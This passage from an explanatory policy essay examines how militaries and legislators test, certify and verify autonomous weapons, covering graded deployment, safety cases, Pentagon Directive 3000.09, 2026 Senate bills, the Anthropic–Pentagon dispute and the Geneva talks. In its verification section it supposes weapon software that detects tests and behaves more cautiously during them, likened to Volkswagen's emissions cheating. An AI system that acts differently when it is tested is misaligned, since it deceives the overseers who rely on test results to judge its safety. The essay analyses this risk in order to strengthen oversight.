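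The supervisor may also have other work. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who oversee semi-autonomous drones in combat, and warns that a pilot rushing through a list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

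This makes supervision most useful where an army has time to wait. A planned strike on a building allows hours for checking. At the checkpoint, the army could gain time by putting a barrier further down the road, so that a truck had to stop before it could threaten anyone. The extra minute might help more than a better classifier, because it would give the sergeant time to notice that nobody was at the machine gun.

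### Building up evidence in stages

An army can put a weapon into service without giving it full authority on the first day. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue that many AI-enabled weapons should enter service only gradually. They draw on "graded autonomy", in which a system takes on riskier unsupervised tasks step by step, much as a hospital gives a junior doctor more responsibility. An army can also approve a few of a system's functions first while it continues to test the rest.

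The army could first install ten copies of the checkpoint gun without ammunition and record each decision about whether to fire. If each gun met 100 harmless vehicles a day, the army would have 30,000 decisions after 30 days. If none were wrong and the decisions were independent, the army could be 95% confident that the error rate for that border in that month was below about one in 10,000. Next, the guns could have ammunition but need a soldier's approval for each shot. Later, they could fire without approval at night, when the road is closed to civilians, with five rounds each.

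Errors in the early stages do little harm, and the test scenes come from the place where the gun will work, but the record comes from a quiet month. Whenever a weapon moves to a new environment, Regan and Davidovic want armies to repeat parts of the testing and ask whether a person or some simpler technology would do the job better. The guidebook similarly recommends certifying a system for particular tasks, so a gun approved for a closed road at night would need new evidence before it could be used in daytime traffic. It also recommends continuing to test a weapon after it enters service, because many of the worst failures are very rare.

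Gradual deployment fails if nobody is willing to move a weapon back a stage. An army that had spent two years moving its guns through the stages might dismiss the first wrong shot as bad luck. A rule written in advance, such as returning every copy of the weapon to the unarmed stage after one unexplained error, would make the error harder to dismiss. In wartime, when conditions had changed most, commanders might also skip stages because they needed the guns at once.

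Armies can combine all this evidence in a safety case, which the guidebook calls an assurance case. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for each claim. For the gun, an army might cite a proof that it can't fire beyond 300 metres and an inspection showing that it can't fire more than five times. The army might also cite the month of recordings to show that the software's error rate is no more than one in 10,000, and tests with planted errors to show that soldiers catch 90% of wrong proposals.

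Multiplying the last two figures gives one wrong attack in 100,000, but this is valid only if the soldiers' mistakes are independent of the machine's. They probably aren't, because a pipe that the software misidentifies as a machine gun at dusk also looks like one on the soldier's screen. If soldiers caught only 20% of the machine's mistakes, the figure would be eight in 100,000.

Writing the argument down makes such a step easier to find and shows which claims need new evidence when the army replaces a camera or moves the gun. But a safety case covers only the dangers its authors thought of. It could correctly list every way to misidentify a truck and still omit the patrol that had taken a wrong turn.

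### Measures between opponents

All these methods restrain one side's weapons. Opposing governments can also agree on confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information and shared practices meant to reduce suspicion. Their effect on a chain of automated reactions depends on whether they change the speed or strength of the replies, or the governments' decisions afterwards.

A hotline mostly affects those later decisions, because an exchange of fire between machines that respond within seconds will be over before anyone picks up the telephone. After the shooting at the checkpoint, a direct line would let one government immediately promise to switch off its guns and let the other ask for proof. But either government could just as easily use the line to give a false explanation.

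If two sides agree to keep their forces a set distance apart, each has more time to decide how to respond. Suppose two swarms of drones fly at 50 metres a second. If they patrol one kilometre apart, either can reach the other in 20 seconds. At 50 kilometres, the flight takes nearly 17 minutes, which is long enough for an officer to look at the sensor records and call the other side. Each side would also have less reason to fire first, since it could wait for better information without losing its swarm. The agreement helps less against faster weapons, since a cruise missile would cross the same 50 kilometres in a little over three minutes.

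Defensive firing rules change how strongly a side retaliates. In the earlier model of retaliation, one side can end the chain of replies on its own by letting its weapons shoot only at incoming missiles and drones, or by requiring a human decision after a single reply.

It is hard to convince the other side that the weapons follow such a rule. Regan and Davidovic point out that nobody can see from the outside whether a weapon uses AI, because this depends on its software, and that any assessment of a rival's software may soon be out of date. A government could show inspectors a defensive rule and install a different one later that day. Distances are easier to check, since radar and satellites can show where the drones are. Inspectors could also measure a physical limit, such as an interceptor range too short to reach the other side's bases.

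Regan and Davidovic suggest that rivals should share knowledge about how to restrict the area in which a weapon works without supervision, and how to shut it down safely if it leaves that area. They acknowledge that this could help an opponent build more effective weapons. But a government also benefits if the weapons facing its soldiers across a border shut down when they should.

Regan and Davidovic also want governments to stop talking about an AI arms race or a decisive advantage, because a frightened rival may deploy its weapons before testing them. They think a public commitment to careful testing could be a "costly signal" that encourages others to do the same. But such a promise is easy to make, even for a government that plans to skip the tests. It would be more convincing if outside observers could watch some of the tests, which they suggest as a later step.

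## Who has to prove that a weapon is reliable enough

Suppose the army has a month of recordings, a five-round limit and a written safety case for the checkpoint gun. Somebody still has to decide whether that is enough, and the decision will often depend on who has the burden of proof. Very low error rates are so hard to establish by testing that the gun's supporters may be unable to show that it is safe, and its critics may be unable to show that it is dangerous. The army would then keep the gun in the warehouse if the burden was on the supporters, and send it to the border if the burden was on the critics.

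### What the law of war requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Proportionality, as in the bridge example, forbids excessive civilian harm. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low.

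None of these rules sets a numerical error rate. The treaty treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but doesn't define how much doubt is needed. What the rule on precautions requires depends on which other weapons the army could use. If a remotely operated gun could guard the checkpoint with fewer wrong attacks, the army might have to use it, even if the autonomous gun rarely made a mistake. But an autonomous gun that wrongly fired on one harmless truck in 100 might be the more careful choice if the only alternative were artillery.

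Judges have tried to use a numerical standard to assess whether artillery attacks were lawful. In 2011, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of the town of Knin in 1995. The trial judges had treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as evidence of unlawful attacks. In 2012, the appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not explained where it came from, and a majority overturned the convictions. Anyone who proposed a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons would also have to explain how they chose it.

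Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This puts the burden on the state before anyone fires the weapon. But the state's own lawyers do the review, no outside body checks it, and the state doesn't have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of its weapons.

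A lawyer reviewing a rifle can learn in an afternoon what it does. For the checkpoint gun, the lawyer would have to rely on the testers, and a legal opinion that the gun can tell farmers from fighters would be no more reliable than their evidence. Article 36 also doesn't specify whether a software update makes a weapon new. A gun updated monthly would need twelve reviews a year if each update counted, and otherwise it could change completely after its only review.

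### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has a more detailed rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Congress was still working from that version in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the directive's definitions needed an update.

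Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before deployment, each time from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised missile defences that protect a crewed ship or base. The checkpoint gun would almost certainly need approval, because it fires by itself on vehicles with people in them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these officials' review, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's 2026 defence act.

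Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request instructions. The design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so a developer could argue that one wrong attack in 1,000 was the lowest rate possible with current technology, and the three officials would have to decide whether that was good enough.

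The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has never had a clear definition. A sergeant who approves each shot at the checkpoint exercises judgment, but an officer who switches the gun on in the morning and leaves also exercises some judgment, and the directive lets officials call either arrangement appropriate.

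This flexibility makes sense because a requirement to approve each shot would suit the checkpoint, but a ship under missile attack could be sunk while its crew waited for approval. The drawback is that an outsider who thinks the Pentagon has allowed too little human judgement can't point to a specific rule it has broken.

### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put much of this policy into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely supports the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would require that operators be able to supervise each system and intervene or stop it. It would also prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand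 would prohibit the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not.

The committee also wants each system to record the data and logic it used to choose targets. After the shooting of the lost patrol, investigators could use such records to learn within hours whether the gun had misidentified the truck or correctly applied a bad rule. The records would help less with a drone that destroys itself in the attack and has no radio link to transmit them first.

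The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. For the checkpoint gun, this would mean paying a team to act as the enemy and giving it enough time to find the pipe angle that fools the software. A single demonstration with cooperative trucks would not be enough. But the team's search, like any search for faults, would not give an error rate.

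Finally, the draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. The committee took substantial parts of the draft's text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), describes such a repository in detail. The military would have to report every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The Pentagon would have to copy aviation safety reporting as far as practicable.

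This would cover the lost patrol, which a recognition test would miss. Near-misses could also reveal a fault much sooner. If soldiers stopped 50 wrong attacks for every one that went through, the army could have dozens of reports before anyone died. To calculate an error rate, though, the army would also have to count correct decisions. Under Kelly's bill, Congress would learn about trends from classified briefings, so the public could not check whether the weapons were improving.

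Kelly's bill is clearer than the directive about who has to prove what. The director of the test office would have to certify any weapon able to select and attack targets without supervision before the military could deploy it. Certification would require independent testers to try to fool the weapon, including with jamming and fake signals, and the weapon would have to be tested again after any significant software update or change of environment. The weapon's supporters would have to prove that it is reliable enough, and somebody outside their programme would judge the evidence.

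Even so, the bill doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. The weapon would have to meet the Pentagon's existing reliability standards, and the test office would have 18 months to publish benchmarks for AI components. Some of the bill's requirements are also easy to avoid. Human operators must be able to supervise a weapon "when appropriate given system design", so a company that designed a drone without a radio link could argue that supervision was not appropriate for it.

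Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter on this point. It would allow an uncrewed weapon that lost communications to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. American drones that attacked everything they saw, as drones reportedly did near Bakhmut, would break that rule. The bill would also make one named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack, however much AI contributed. That would make it clear whom to blame, but the commander would still need someone else's test results to know whether the weapon was safe to use.

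### A bigger job for a smaller test office

The committee's draft would give the test office an important new job. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The effect of the cut would depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the office can examine 12 weapons a year now but only four after the cut. If no weapon can enter service without the office's certificate, eight would have to wait, and generals would ask for waivers or press the office to sign after a quicker look. If weapons can enter service unless the office objects, those eight would go to the troops without an independent examination. The first arrangement is safer but would be hard to maintain in a war.

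The committee may also have given the weapons' users a large part in testing them. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the head of a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems would be the main authority for operational tests of those systems. The American armed services already test much of their own equipment. The people who will use a weapon have a strong interest in finding out whether it works, but they also want to receive it on time. An independent office with enough staff to repeat some of their tests would be a useful check.

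Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan for guidelines on software that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. The guidelines would cover decision-support systems, which the directive's senior review mostly leaves out because a person makes the final decision.

The June draft was only a committee's proposal. A motion to begin considering it failed in the Senate on 14 July, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On 8 December, the committee's leaders released a compromise text based on the Senate committee's draft and the bill the House had passed (Senate Armed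 Services Committee, 2026). The testing rules and repository described above come from the June draft, and the compromise may differ.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly over who should judge whether AI is reliable enough for weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

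In a public statement that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but objected that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to control them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

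If both statements were sincere, the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out a weapon than about which weapons to build. The Pentagon has a strong argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to defend the country. The Pentagon knows the missions, the enemy and the other safeguards around a weapon, and it can keep a model from firing weapons even if the contract would allow it. A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard when the government can buy from a competitor.

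Anthropic has the better argument about the phrase "any lawful purpose". No law sets a maximum error rate, so a use can be formally lawful even if nobody has shown that the software is reliable enough for it. The company also knows things about its model that the Pentagon may not, such as how it was trained and where it failed in private tests. But neither side can know how the model would behave inside a particular weapon without testing the whole system. Anthropic could give its records of failures to the test office, which could then decide whether the system is reliable enough, but only if it had the staff to do so and the authority to refuse approval.

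### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed international rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a softened agreement to keep talking. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports the conference chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Both descriptions are fair, because the states will work on a text but have not agreed that it will be binding.

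The News International reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules that about 100 countries wanted, and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations, but they did not succeed. Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop the weapons, according to ABC News.

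China has taken a position between these camps. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but described them very narrowly. One listed feature was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that could be switched off could therefore fall outside the ban, even if it often attacked the wrong people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed a stricter standard. Since 2021, it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with any that target people. The ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) again called on governments to set rules. The first ban would put the burden of proof on the army, since a weapon would be illegal until its users understood it. However, the ban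 wouldn't settle how much understanding is sufficient.

The convention makes decisions by consensus, which ABC News notes allows any single country to block an agreement. In practice, this puts the burden on supporters of a treaty to persuade every major producer of the weapons. They could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could be much stronger, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties. An agreement without them would not cover many of the weapons most likely to encounter each other in a great-power crisis.

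### Checking another country's weapons

Even a treaty that all these countries signed would be hard to verify. Traditional arms control often works by counting large objects. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads. An inspector who counted 500 drones would not know whether they attacked by themselves, because that depends on their software. An operator may even be able to turn that ability on or off with a setting.

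Governments could at least check whether a weapon's software had changed. A standard program can turn any file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The checkpoint gun's owner could give its neighbour the hash of the approved software without revealing the software. After the patrol's death, inspectors could calculate the hash again from the gun's memory. If the two hashes matched, they would know that the gun had contained the approved file.

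This would be useful after an incident, but it wouldn't show how well the approved software worked. The owner could also have changed a camera or a separate settings file, or stored the approved file in the gun while running a different one. If a drone had exploded, there might be nothing left to check.

To learn about the error rate, the neighbour could bring its own trucks to a test range and drive them past a sealed gun. Ruling out an error rate of 1% would take 299 tests without an error, and the owner would have reason to refuse them because any mistake would show the neighbour how to fool the gun. The neighbour would also have reason to doubt the results, because the gun's software might detect the test and switch to more cautious settings. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. It deceived regulators for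 years, even though they could buy the cars and take them apart.

The two governments would also have to agree on what the tests should represent. Tests that resembled a crisis would require each government to reveal how its forces would behave in one.

If a government announced a low error rate, its rival would have little reason to believe it, but actual mistakes could discredit the claim. Suppose a country claims one wrong attack in three million decisions, and its weapons make 300,000 decisions a month. If the claim were true and the errors were independent, a month with two or more wrong attacks would occur only about once in 200 months. A rival that saw two in one month could reasonably conclude that the claim was wrong or that the weapons shared a fault. But it would need to know how many decisions the weapons had made, which only their owner knows.
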